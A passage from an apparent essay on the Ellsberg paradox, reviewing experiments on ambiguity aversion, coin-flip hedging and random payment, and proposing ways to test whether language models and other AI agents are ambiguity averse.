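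| By the experimenter | 0.462 | 0.102 | 0.288 |
| By two participants | 0.477 | 0.114 | 0.257 |
| By numbers from envelopes | 0.471 | 0.092 | 0.225 |
| By city temperatures | 0.492 | 0.066 | 0.255 |

The groups did not differ significantly on either index, and all four were ambiguity averse on average. Li and colleagues recommend the first method, combined with a free choice of colour, because it is the simplest.

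Their result doesn't show that suspicion is absent from ordinary experiments, because all four groups could choose which colour to bet on, and that choice may already have removed most of the suspicion. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice can't remove all of it. An experimenter who knew that most people favour red could put in fewer red balls. But a student with a sharp prior who thought of this could bet on the other colour.

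The results with the envelopes are hard to explain on either of the main readings. A participant drew a number from 0 to 100 to set how many of the 100 chips in the two-colour urn were green, so each colour had a chance of one half. Someone who trusted the procedure had no reason to hold a wide credal set, and a maxmin agent that worked out the odds would have a matching probability of 0.5. Yet this group was about as averse as the others. It was also the least consistent, as only 48 per cent of its members gave answers that agreed with their direct choices in all three tasks, compared with 67 per cent when the experimenter filled the urns.

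These experiments may therefore partly measure difficulty with two-step chances. This fits an experiment by Halevy (2007), mentioned by Chen, in which people who were sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to reduce a two-step lottery to a single probability, while people who were neutral could do it.

### Where the results conflict

Who filled the urn mattered in Dominiak and Duersch's aligned treatment and apparently in Chen's sessions, but not in the experiments of Li and colleagues or of Oechssler and Roomets. Other participants filled the urn both in Chen's study and for one of Li and colleagues' groups. Chen found a preference for the uncertain bets, but Li and colleagues' group had a *b* of 0.114.

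The best explanation may be that both experiments with positive results gave people a reason to hope. A decider with an aligned filler could hope that the filler had picked her colour. Chen's participants could hope that others had sent the same symbol. The experiments that removed a possible opponent without giving people such a hope found little change.

This explanation is incomplete. Chen also reports a 2020 experiment by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which fellow subjects filled the urn and ambiguity aversion was absent. People who follow the rule of thumb that Morris describes might avoid the urn whoever fills it. The evidence suggests that conscious suspicion of the experimenter isn't the main cause of the human pattern, though a minority of people may be suspicious.

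### Sealing the urn for an AI system

A test of an AI system should combine three safeguards: the urn's filler has no stake in the bet, the filler commits to the mix in a way people can check, and the system freely chooses which colour to bet on.

1. The experimenter pays the filler a flat fee. He decides how many of 100 balls are red and how many black, by any method he likes, and tells nobody.
2. He writes down the mix and a long random string, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. The random string stops people from discovering the mix by trying all 101 possibilities.
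3. The agent reads a description of the procedure along with the fingerprint. It may bet on red or black from this urn, or take a known bet that wins with a chance of 0.49.
4. After the agent has answered, a public lottery picks a number from 1 to 100, which decides the ball. The red balls have the lowest numbers.
5. The filler publishes his record, and anybody can check it against the fingerprint.

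An agent that has a sharp prior and trusts the procedure must give at least one colour a probability of 0.5 or more, so it bets on the unknown urn. This holds for an agent with a fixed pessimistic prior and for a suspicious agent that now sees no danger. But a maxmin agent whose credal set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 values a bet on either colour at 0.4, so it takes the known bet.

The known chance of 0.49 leaves little room for doubt about the seal. A known chance of 0.45 would allow for up to a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and the maxmin agent would still take the known bet. A better test is to measure the matching probability twice, first with an ordinary unknown urn and then with the sealed one. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 would point to suspicion.

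A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 once the agent trusted the seal wouldn't show that it had a sharp prior, because a maxmin agent that allowed any chance of cheating from 0 to 0.2 would make the same change.

If the matching probability stays at 0.4, the agent may have a credal set or a known-urn habit, or it may not trust the seal. Distrust is a serious possibility for language models. Li and colleagues' students could look inside the urns, and Oechssler and Roomets's students had hammered in the nails, but a model that receives a single prompt has only the word of whoever wrote it, the person it might distrust. Its conversation may end before the filler opens his record. Researchers could let the model look up the fingerprint on a public page dated before the conversation and compute hashes with a tool, but the model would still depend on somebody else to check the result.

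The fingerprint means nothing to an agent trained by reinforcement learning unless the agent learned its meaning in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents with a negative β, and those agents learned that draws went against them. They would need experience of sealed urns with fair draws before a seal could reassure them.

The justification motive that Curley and colleagues found could also persist despite every safeguard. It may be strong in language models trained on human feedback, since "I chose the urn with known odds" is easy to defend whoever filled the other one.

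### A filler who can run the model first

The fingerprint shows that the filler set the mix before the agent bet, but not that he was unaware of what the bet would be. He can send the same prompt to the same model a hundred times, see that it usually picks red, and fill the urn with black balls. If the fingerprint in the prompt affects the answer, he can try random strings until one makes the model pick the colour he has left out. His record would pass every check in step 5.

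*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar problem. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Her predictions are right three times out of four, so whichever box he takes has a 0.25 chance of holding $3. The box is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents by buying it.

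A buyer who follows causal decision theory buys a box anyway. He evaluates an option by what choosing it would cause, and nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes. He also knows that at most one box is empty, so whatever he thinks the seller predicted, he must give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or more of holding $3. He therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory treats his own choice as evidence of what the seller predicted, and keeps his dollar.

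The inference from "at most one box is empty" to "some box has at least an even chance" also led the trusting agent to accept the sealed urn. Suppose the filler predicts the agent's colour with an accuracy of 0.75, and puts in 30 balls of that colour and 70 of the other. Whichever colour the agent picks, its chance of winning is 0.4, as it was when an informed person usually offered the scarcer colour. An agent that follows causal decision theory and has no idea which colour it will pick gives each colour a 0.5 chance of winning, so it bets on the unknown urn and wins 40 per cent of the time. An agent that treats its choice as evidence gives either colour a 0.4 chance and takes the known bet.

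That second agent has a sharp prior and believes the urn is sealed, but its matching probabilities are 0.4 and 0.4, the same as those of the maxmin agent with a set from 0.4 to 0.6. If the agent's choice can be predicted, an experimenter can't conclude from a refusal that the agent has a credal set.

The filler does not need to be very good at predicting. If he fills the urn entirely with the colour he expects the agent to reject, and is right 52 per cent of the time, the agent's chance of winning is 0.48, just below that of the known bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most people are predictable enough to be exploited this way. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A deterministic program is much easier to exploit, since anyone who knows its source code can predict it perfectly.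 Raising a language model's temperature helps only as far as it evens out the choice between colours. If the model picks red in 90 per cent of runs, a filler who expects red will be right 90 per cent of the time.

An urn can be filled to the agent's disadvantage even if the person offering the bet knows no more than the agent, as Ellsberg's condition requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which an outside predictor fills the boxes and gives them to a seller who never looks inside. The seller is then as ignorant as the buyer, but the boxes are still set against the buyer.

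The flat fee also matters because a filler who can predict the agent but gains nothing from its losses has no reason to use his prediction against it. A filler whose interests matched the agent's would use the prediction to make the bet win. For stronger protection, the filler could be someone without access to the model, or could publish the fingerprint before the developer trained the model. Researchers could also use something like Oechssler and Roomets's box, whose results nobody can steer towards a chosen colour. Setting the mix by a lottery with stated odds would also prevent steering, but the chance of each colour would then be known, leaving no ambiguity to test. Having the agent toss a coin to pick its colour would stop the filler predicting its choice, but could also give a maxmin agent a reason to accept.

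Researchers can also test for fear of prediction directly. In both conditions, they seal the urn and keep the filler's motive hostile. They tell the agent in one condition that the filler was able to run it beforehand, and in the other that he set the mix before the model existed. An agent with a sharp prior that treats its choice as evidence and believes both statements should decline to bet on the unknown urn in the first condition and accept in the second. A maxmin agent whose credal set depends only on the stated contents should decline in both.

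## What does a coin flip between the colours reveal?

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg that an agent that avoids the unknown urn can escape its uncertainty about the mix by tossing a fair coin, then betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds a share *m* of red balls and the rest are black, the chance of winning is ½*m* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½, whatever the value of *m*.

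1. The coin lands heads half the time, and the bet on red then wins with a chance of *m*.
2. It lands tails half the time, and the bet on black then wins with a chance of 1 − *m*.
3. The overall chance is 0.5 · *m* + 0.5 · (1 − *m*) = 0.5.

If 10 of the unknown urn's 100 balls are red, flipping a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on wins with a chance of 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The chance is the same for every mix of colours, so the bettor needs no opinion about it. Raiffa concluded that nobody has a reason to strictly prefer a known urn that also wins half the time. If the known bet wins with a chance of only 0.49, the coin flip is better for every possible mix. The method also works in Ellsberg's single urn, where a coin flip between black and yellow wins with a chance of one third, the same as red.

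Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, extends the argument beyond urns to a World Cup final. A person with no idea which country will win can flip a coin to decide which one to bet on, and then has an even chance of the prize whoever wins.

The calculation holds only if the coin is fair, nothing about the urn depends on how it lands, every ball is red or black, and the bettor sticks to the colour the coin picks. Ten green balls, for example, would cut the chance of winning to 0.45. Kuzmics and colleagues note that a person who dislikes ambiguity might still not use the coin because he never thinks of it, doesn't follow the reasoning, has no coin, or can't commit to the result. If heads leaves him with a bet on red that he dislikes, he will want to flip again, and may end up with the known urn after all. An experimenter can remove most of these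 obstacles by offering a "coin bet" as a single option and tossing the coin for him.

### Who should take the coin bet

Suppose an agent must choose between the coin bet and a bet with a known 0.49 chance of winning. The table compares a bet on a named colour, here red, with the coin bet for five agents.

| Agent | Value of a bet on red | Value of the coin bet | Choice against 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
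| Fixed pessimistic prior, 40 red balls expected | 0.40 | 0.50 | Coin bet |
| Suspicion that the filler stocked the urn against the agent's colour in advance | 0.40 | 0.50 | Coin bet |
| Suspicion, with a 0.1 chance that somebody makes the bet lose after the flip | 0.45 | 0.45 | Known bet |
| Maxmin rule, set from 0.45 to 0.55, averaging over the coin within each mix | 0.45 | 0.50 | Coin bet |
| Maxmin rule, same set, worst case after each side of the coin | 0.45 | 0.45 | Known bet |

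If the known bet had exactly a 0.5 chance of winning, the three agents that take the coin bet would be indifferent between the two bets. The agent with the fixed prior would expect to do better by betting on black, so the experimenter has to leave that option out.

Someone who filled the urn in advance would have to predict the coin flip to hurt an agent that uses it to choose a colour, but someone who can interfere after the flip would not.

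The two maxmin agents have the same credal set and differ only in the order of two steps. The first averages over heads and tails for each possible mix and gets 0.5 every time, so its worst case is 0.5. The second finds the worst case for each coin result before averaging. It values both the bet on red it would hold after heads and the bet on black it would hold after tails at 0.45, so it values the coin bet at 0.45.

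An agent that accepts the coin bet could therefore have a fixed prior, fear a filler who acted in advance, or have a credal set. Refusal is more informative if the agent first comes to trust a commitment covering both the mix and the draw, such as a sealed record and a public lottery. An agent that believes nobody can react to the coin has no reason left for suspicion, and the coin bet is worth 0.5 on any sharp prior. Refusal then counts against suspicion as the explanation, including the fear of being predicted, which sealing the urn alone could not remove. The remaining explanations are the second maxmin agent and the known-urn habit.

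An agent with a habit of always picking stated odds will probably take the coin bet if the prompt describes it as winning "with a 50 per cent chance", but may decline the same bet if the prompt describes only the coin and the unknown urn. The wording should not affect the other agents' choices, provided they can do the arithmetic.

### Does the coin really remove the uncertainty?

Economists disagree about which of the two maxmin agents is reasoning correctly. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, studied agents whose degrees of belief need not add up to 1, for instance 0.45 for red and 0.45 for black. They found that whether such an agent prefers to randomise depends on how the theorist describes the coin. In the Anscombe-Aumann framework, each colour of ball leads to a lottery, and the coin flip is part of that lottery. The coin bet gives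 the same even lottery for red and for black, so the agent can strictly prefer it to betting on either colour. In Savage's framework, the coin flip is part of the state of the world, so there are four states, such as "red and heads". There the agent never strictly prefers to randomise, and is indifferent unless it prefers one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.

The second framework has a drawback. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, draw on a result by Klibanoff (2001) to argue that agents who avoid the unknown urn and are indifferent to the coin should see the coin and the ball as connected. The maxmin agent that uses the worst case after each side of the coin shows why. It calculates with 45 red balls after heads and 55 after tails, but a sealed urn can't hold both numbers. It values the coin bet as if somebody changed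 the urn after the coin landed, although it need not believe that anybody will.

There is still something to say for that agent. After the toss, it holds a plain bet on red or a plain bet on black, and if it disliked both before the toss, it is hard to see what the toss has improved. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger, 2015) shows a related general result: an agent is indifferent to randomising in advance if it is dynamically consistent, meaning that it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes.

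A compromise is to let the protection a coin toss gives depend on timing. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that a toss before the uncertain event may protect the agent only as judged before the toss, whereas a toss after the event can give it even odds whatever has happened. Most earlier theory treated the two as equivalent. In Ke and Zhang (2020), *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, the agent thinks of "nature" as choosing twice, first a set of distributions before the agent moves and then one distribution from that set afterwards. Randomising protects against the first choice but not the second.

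Suppose a bag holds two chips, and the agent thinks 0, 1 or 2 of them may be red and the rest blue. The agent bets on red if a coin lands heads and on blue if it lands tails. If somebody filled the bag before the toss, the bet has an even chance under each of the three contents. If somebody fills it after the toss, the agent can imagine no red chips after heads and no blue chips after tails, in which case the bet always loses. For a sealed urn, averaging over the toss within each possible mix therefore seems the better-founded way to use a credal set, though an agent with a credal set may not use it that way.

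Saito's later paper allows for agents in between. It gives a weight δ to the value of a randomisation that removes the uncertainty and 1 − δ to the value of one that doesn't. With a set from 0.45 to 0.55 and δ at one half, the coin bet is worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.475. When an agent may choose its own colour and has no favourite, Saito shows that it will give up

(1 − δ) · *w* / 2

in expected payoff to avoid the unknown urn, where *w* is the width of the set. An agent with a set of width 0.1 and δ at zero gives up 0.05, and so does one with a set of width 0.2 and δ at one half. The experimenter can separate them by also measuring what each gives up when somebody else has fixed the colour, because δ then drops out. The first agent still gives up 0.05, but the second gives up 0.10.

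Letting the agent choose the colour when the urn is sealed protects it against an informed opponent, but also lets it choose by a mental coin toss. If δ is 1, a maxmin agent then has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, however wide its credal set, so it will look as if it had a sharp prior. Saito points out that Ellsberg's own questions fixed the colour before asking about the urn, which rules out this kind of mixing.

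### Do people who avoid the urn like the coin?

Many theories of ambiguity aversion assume that agents who dislike the unknown urn like to mix bets on it. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this with 90 people in Mannheim. They used a coin that a participant supplied, a known urn with ten white and ten yellow balls, and an unknown urn with 20 balls. Participants chose between each ticket and a rising series of sure payments, which gave a price for the ticket. One ticket, the "chameleon ticket", became a bet on yellow in the unknown urn if the coin landed heads and a bet on white if it landed tails.

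Two participants gave inconsistent answers. Of the other 88, 53 valued white and yellow in the unknown urn equally, and 35 of these were ambiguity averse. Under the theories, all 35 should value the chameleon ticket above a ticket for one colour, but only 6 did, while 17 valued it the same and 12 valued it less. If these people were maxmin agents, most of them didn't treat the coin as protection.

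The 12 people who disliked the coin fit neither maxmin agent, since the coin bet is never worth less than the worse of its two halves. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that these people wanted to know their colour, disliked a complicated ticket or disliked losing control. Any of these motives could make someone without a credal set refuse the coin bet, so refusal is weaker evidence of a credal set in people than in theory.

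The payment method makes the result harder to interpret. Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every decision, at 10 cents per winning ticket, because random payment would have added another lottery. But a person who holds both a white and a yellow ticket can already balance one against the other, and *Randomize at your own Risk* objects that this gave perfect insurance to anybody who looked at all the tickets together. Dominiak and Schnedler had tried to prevent this by not telling participants which tickets were coming. About 55 per cent still preferred the known urn, in line with other studies.

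### Random payment is a coin too

When an experimenter pays for one of several questions at random, the choice between a question on red and a question on black hedges against the urn's unknown mix of colours, as Raiffa's coin does. This hedge works only for a person who treats the questions as one problem rather than taking each on its own.

*Randomize at your own Risk* measured how many people do each. Its main study compared five groups, 434 people in total, who chose between two bags of two poker chips. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant accepting a smaller prize.

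- In the first group, each person chose a colour and then a bag, and that single choice counted.
- In the "before" group, each person drew a sealed envelope that held the question that would count, and then answered both the red and the blue question.
- In the "after" group, people answered both questions, a participant drew the chips, and only then did a die decide which question counted.
- The last two groups repeated the "before" and "after" procedures with six questions instead of two.

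Half of the first group took the known bag. In the "before" group, 28.7 per cent took it for both colours, and in the "after" group 25.3 per cent did. The shares were similar in the groups with six questions. The experimenters infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse people combined their questions into one problem, and that random payment hid their aversion. They estimated this by comparing groups, since nobody took part in more than one.

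Pure guessing would have produced nearly the same figures, because a guesser takes the known bag half the time on one question and a quarter of the time on both of two. The experimenters checked for guessing, which would have made the four possible pairs of answers about equally common. In the two groups together, 72 of 174 people took the unknown bag for both colours, while only 15 took it for red alone. Guessing would also have made about three quarters of the six-question answers inconsistent, but the actual answers were much more consistent. A minority of guessers could still account for part of the drop.

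The timing of the die made no significant difference (p = 0.73), which surprised the experimenters. A person who applies the worst case after learning which question counts should have avoided the unknown bag in the "before" group but not in the "after" group. People who used the random payment as protection seem to have done so in both groups, which fits the first kind of maxmin agent better than the second.

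The follow-up, with 215 people, varied when the experimenters filled the unknown bag. If they fill it after the random choice of question, Saito's and Ke and Zhang's accounts imply that the random choice offers no protection against ambiguity. Yet the two groups with random payment showed 11 percentage points less ambiguity aversion than the two groups with a single choice. This is weak evidence (p = 0.093), and the pandemic stopped the study before it reached its planned size. The study found no sign that people with a single choice tossed coins in their heads.

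This doesn't show that the people who switched had credal sets, because someone who fears that the experimenter has guessed his colour would also avoid the bag when he picks one colour and accept it when a die roll decides the question. Dominiak and Duersch argue that a subject who thinks about the motives of whoever filled the bag has already begun to treat the choices as one problem, so suspicious people may be especially likely to combine them.

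Random payment can distort measurements as well as choices. A maxmin agent with a credal set from 0.4 to 0.6 has a matching probability of 0.4 for each colour if it treats each question alone. Suppose the experimenter instead pays for one row, picked at random from a list for red and a matching list for black. If the agent takes the unknown urn for both colours in the rows where the known bet wins with a chance of *q*, it has a 0.5 chance of winning when one of those two rows is picked, so it switches at *q* = 0.5 on both lists. Its matching probabilities then add up to 1, like those of an agent with a fixed prior. The students in Rotterdam who bet on the stock index were also paid for only one of many choices. Hedging may therefore be another reason, besides the lack of anybody to suspect, why they showed no ambiguity aversion on average.

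### One prompt or many

A researcher who asks a language model about red and black in the same prompt lets it hedge between the colours, as random payment let the people in these experiments do, even if the prompt doesn't mention random payment. If both bets count and a single ball decides them, choosing the unknown urn both times is certain to win exactly one prize. A maxmin agent that considers the two answers together will accept both bets, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it has a sharp prior.

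Separate conversations avoid this, because a model without memory across them faces each question alone, as the people in the single-choice group did. But the model may again imagine a different urn in each conversation. It may do the same when a single prompt presents two scenarios and tells it to treat them as "completely separate".

Researchers could compare both designs. If a model avoids the unknown urn in separate conversations but accepts it when one prompt offers both colours on the same urn, its avoidance was not a strict habit. The switch wouldn't identify a credal set, because a model that expects few balls of whatever colour the prompt names would also switch. If the model keeps choosing the known urn in the joint prompt, even at a small cost, it may be treating the questions in isolation, as people often do.

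Asking the model a single question avoids both problems. The model chooses between a bet with a known 0.49 chance of winning and a bet on whichever of two colours it prefers, where the chance of each colour is unknown. However, the model might still pick the colour at random.

### A model's own randomness

Language models normally produce text by random sampling. If a model would answer "red" in half of its runs and "black" in the other half, its answer is already a coin toss that happens after the filler has sealed the urn. A maxmin agent might count this as protection and choose the unknown urn without mentioning a coin.

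The protection is only as good as the balance between the colours. If the model answers "red" with a probability of 0.9, its chance of winning is

0.9 · *m* + 0.1 · (1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.8 · *m*.

If a model picks red 90% of the time and the other colour otherwise, its chance of winning is between 0.46 and 0.54 when the share of red is between 0.45 and 0.55. Its worst case is therefore 0.46, barely above the 0.45 of always betting on red. At a temperature of zero, the model ordinarily gives the same answer every time, and even this small protection disappears. The model may also not know its own probabilities, or may not stick to the result of a flip. If it writes out its reasoning, it can "toss a coin", get red, and then reconsider, as a person might flip again.

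An external coin is cleaner than one the model flips itself, because the model doesn't have to produce balanced outputs or commit to the result. The researcher can include the coin bet among the options and say that a public random number, generated after the model answers, will choose the colour. Running the same question with and without this option, at a temperature of zero, would show how far the model responds to an explicit hedge.

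Variable answers are not evidence that a model prefers to hedge. Adeney studied people choosing between gambles with stated odds, who might mix their choices because they like mixtures or because their choices vary by chance. Fewer than 15 per cent of the observations fitted a taste for mixtures, and about 75 per cent fitted random variation. Sampling makes a language model's answers vary whatever its beliefs about the urn, so a researcher can infer even less from a 50–50 split between red and black.

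### Training on the average

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts an agent to raise its average reward over many episodes, and this averaging can have the same effect as flipping a coin to choose a colour. Suppose the mix in the unknown urn stays the same throughout training, and red and black are equally likely to be the winning colour in each episode. An agent that always picks the unknown urn then wins half its episodes on average, whatever the mix. If the known bet wins 49 per cent of the time, training favours the unknown urn, so the agent learns to accept it whether or not anyone meant the agent to dislike ambiguity.

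A designer who wants a cautious agent might train it against the worst mix, but the result depends on the order of the steps. If the designer first averages over episodes and then takes the worst mix, the unknown urn scores

min over *m* of [0.5 · *m* + 0.5 · (1 − *m*)] = 0.5.

If the designer takes the worst mix separately for each paying colour and then averages, with mixes from 0.45 to 0.55, the score is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45. An agent trained on this score learns to avoid the unknown urn when offered a 0.49 bet, whereas the first agent learns to take the urn, although the designer allowed the same mixes in both cases. In this second kind of training, the environment changes the urn's mix depending on the paying colour, so the agent could equally have learned a sharp and accurate expectation that the mix will be unfavourable. Similarly, the agents that Grau-Moya and colleagues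 trained with a negative β faced an environment that tilted the draw after each choice, so flipping a coin beforehand to pick the colour would not have protected them.

An agent may also have trained on episodes in which only red was rewarded. Its average reward from the unknown urn then equalled the share of red balls, and it had no way to hedge. If it now refuses the coin bet, it may have learned that the unknown urn gave low rewards but never learned how choosing a colour by coin flip changes the odds.

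## What if the unknown urn is avoided when it cannot be the worse bet?

An agent with a credal set and an agent that fears a stacked urn both avoid the unknown urn because it might hold a bad mix. Experimenters can test both explanations by offering a bet where the unknown urn is at least as good as the known urn, whatever its mix. An agent that still prefers the known urn may not see this, may distrust the draw itself, or may choose the known urn out of habit.

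### Two balls that must match

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered people such a bet. The known urn held 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the unknown urn held an unstated mix of the two colours. Two balls were drawn from the same urn with replacement, and the subject won $3 if their colours matched. Suppose a share *r* of the balls are red.

1. Both balls are red with a chance of *r*².
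2. Both balls are blue with a chance of (1 − *r*)².
3. The chance of a match is therefore *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which equals 0.5 + 2(*r* − 0.5)².

A square can't be negative, so the chance is never below the known urn's 0.5. It is 0.52 for a 60/40 mix in either direction and 0.68 for an 80/20 mix.

No sharp prior over the mixes can therefore make the unknown urn the worse bet. An agent that thinks all 101 mixes of 100 balls equally likely gives it a 0.67 chance of winning. A maxmin agent that considers an even mix possible values it at 0.5 and is indifferent. The worst a hostile filler can do is copy the known urn. He can't gain by predicting the subject's colour, because she doesn't name one, so she also has no use for Raiffa's coin to choose it.

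Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 Americans online, chosen to match the population in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed attention and consistency checks. Subjects priced each bet between $0 and $3 instead of choosing between bets, and they saw most bets twice. Prices help identify ties, since somebody who is indifferent between two bets should give both the same price.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average price |
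|---|---|---|
| One ball from the known urn, subject picks the colour | 0.50 | $1.18 |
| Two balls from the known urn | 0.50 | $1.10 |
| Two balls from the unknown urn | At least 0.50 | $1.01 |

Jabarian and Lazarus had picked the unknown mix at random, with every mix equally likely. The bet was therefore worth $2.01 on average, against $1.50 for the other two, although the subjects could not have known this.

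About 55 per cent of subjects priced the one-ball known bet above the two-ball unknown bet, and about 45 per cent priced the two-ball known bet above that same unknown bet. An earlier version under the same title, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), reported only the 55 per cent and introduced it as a comparison of the two-ball bets. The 45 per cent is the better measure of avoiding the unknown urn, because the 55 per cent also includes people who dislike betting on two balls. The prices also reflect this dislike, since about half of the 17-cent gap between the top and bottom rows appears when the known bet changes from one ball to two. The remaining gap of about 8.5 cents is too large to attribute to noisy pricing (t = 7.4).

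### Did people understand the bet?

Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, and that misunderstanding is not the main reason for their choices. To check this, they asked 179 of the subjects to price two-ball bets on urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100 and 95 to 100 red balls. The average prices were $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08, and 147 subjects ranked the three correctly. Seeing these bets had no significant effect on how people priced the unknown urn.

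I don't think this settles the matter. A subject can rank the three urns correctly just by noticing that an almost entirely red urn will probably produce two red balls, without noticing that an urn with more balls of one colour helps her even if she doesn't know which colour it is. Jabarian and Lazarus suggest a follow-up in which subjects learn only that at least 95 of the balls share a colour. Another group of 192 subjects priced a bet that three balls from the known urn would all match. They priced it at 98 cents, although it wins one time in four and is worth 75 cents on average, so their prices tracked the chances only loosely.

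The same 192 people priced a bet on one ball from each of two separate unknown urns about the same as a bet on two balls from a single unknown urn. They may therefore have imagined that somebody refilled the single urn between draws. Jabarian and Lazarus reply that the chance of a match would still be at least 0.5 if the same procedure set both mixes. But a maxmin agent might let the two mixes differ. With 40 red balls in 100 at the first draw and 60 at the second, the chance of a match is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so such an agent could still avoid the unknown urn.

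Another group priced bets that drew one ball from each kind of urn. If the unknown urn comes first, the bet wins half the time, even if a cheat picks the first ball by hand, because the second ball comes from the 50/50 urn. If the known urn comes first, a cheat could adjust the unknown urn after seeing which colour the subject needed. A maxmin agent that takes the worst case after the first ball would also price the bet lower in this order only.

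Subjects priced the two orders about equally, and both significantly below a bet on two balls from the known urn. Neither a credal set nor fear of the unknown urn can explain the low price when the unknown urn comes first. That low price is the experiment's best evidence for a known-urn habit, although subjects may just have found a bet with two urns more complicated.

### Two free draws before the bet

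Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested a condition called monotonicity. An agent that satisfies it never chooses an option when another available option is better whatever the mix in the urn. Expected utility satisfies monotonicity, as do the maxmin rule and most other theories of ambiguity aversion.

The known urn again held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. Before any bet took effect, a helper would draw two balls from the unknown urn, with replacement, and show them to everybody. Subjects had to choose in advance whether to bet on white, green or yellow after each of the four possible results.

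The most common plan, which 13 of the 27 subjects chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. There is a better plan for every mix that contains both colours. Let *m* be the share of green balls.

1. Green then yellow has a chance of *m*(1 − *m*), and so does yellow then green.
2. Suppose the subject bets on green after the first of these results and on yellow after the second. She then wins with a chance of *m* in one case and 1 − *m* in the other.
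3. The two cases are equally likely, so after a mixed result she wins half the time on average, whereas white wins 49 per cent of the time.

The order of the draws thus serves the same purpose as a fair coin. Eighteen of the 27 subjects (67 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 83 per cent) chose a plan that another plan beats in this way. The other nine chose plans that fit a single prior. Nobody chose a plan that violates expected utility but satisfies monotonicity.

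Of the 17 subjects who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have chosen white without the free draws. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that the same motives drive choices in their task and in Ellsberg's. If so, the standard theories of ambiguity aversion probably don't best explain Ellsberg's results either.

The inference rests on a very small mistake made by few people. Mixed results come up at most half the time, so betting on white after them lowers the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, which is worth 5 cents on a $10 prize. People also have to consider the four answers together to see the better plan. A maxmin agent that considers each answer separately would choose white after a mixed result, and the random-payment experiments suggest that many ambiguity-averse people treat questions that way.

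In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics and colleagues avoided this problem by offering some subjects the coin bet as an option, and 20 of 54 (37 per cent) still chose white. Another group first watched two short videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball comes out, and the other explained that neither side of the coin leads to a bet with a known chance. Of this group, 13 of 56 (23 per cent) chose white. These 13 are the most likely of all the subjects in these experiments to have a known-urn habit, though some may still not have followed the argument.

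### Are people avoiding complexity?

Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, suggest that people have a sharp prior over the mixes but dislike complicated bets. In their model, a person subtracts a fixed amount δ from every prize of a complicated bet. Suppose the prizes are *H* and *L*, and she estimates the chance of winning *H* at θ. She prefers the complicated bet to a simple even chance of the same prizes only if

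θ > ½ + δ / (*H* − *L*).

Suppose the prize is $100 and δ is $5. Somebody who thinks red and black equally likely values a bet on either colour in the unknown urn at $50 − $5 = $45, so her matching probability for each colour is 0.45. A maxmin agent with a set from 0.45 to 0.55 has the same matching probabilities. But if the prize rises to $200, she values the bet at $100 − $5 = $95 and her matching probability rises to 0.475, while the maxmin agent's stays at 0.45.

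Kovářík and colleagues had 717 students rank four bets. In the first wave, each bet had a 0.625 chance of winning, provided that an unknown chip was equally likely to be either colour. The simple bet used a bag of five white and three black chips. The second used a coin toss to choose between two bags, the third used two tosses, and the fourth used a bag with six chips of unknown colour and two of the student's chosen colour. With the smaller of two top prizes, 70 per cent preferred the simple bet to the single toss, 73 per cent to the double toss and 81 per cent to the unknown chips. A maxmin agent that calculated the chances correctly would have been indifferent among the first three bets.

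People seem to have had a further reason to avoid the unknown chips. In a second wave, the unknown bag held one chip of the student's colour and one of unknown colour, so it had only two possible contents. Even so, 72 per cent preferred a bet in which a die chose among three bags. With a top prize of 100 instead of 50, the share preferring the simple bag to the unknown one stayed at about 81 per cent in the first wave and rose from 80 to 89 per cent in the second. The model allows for this because people may estimate chances more carefully when more is at stake, but a model that lets the share move in either direction is hard to refute. Kovářík and colleagues call some of their findings statistically weak.

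Two other results favour complexity as the explanation. In the two-ball experiment, Jabarian and Lazarus told 158 subjects that a lottery would set the mix, with every mix equally likely. A match then has a calculable chance of 0.67, yet people priced this bet about as low as the one on the unknown urn. Kovářík and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Chew and co-authors on urns with either *n* or 100 − *n* red balls. People paid less as *n* rose from 50, but when the urn was either all red or all black, they paid as much as for the known urn. A maxmin agent should like that urn least, since its bet might have no chance of winning.

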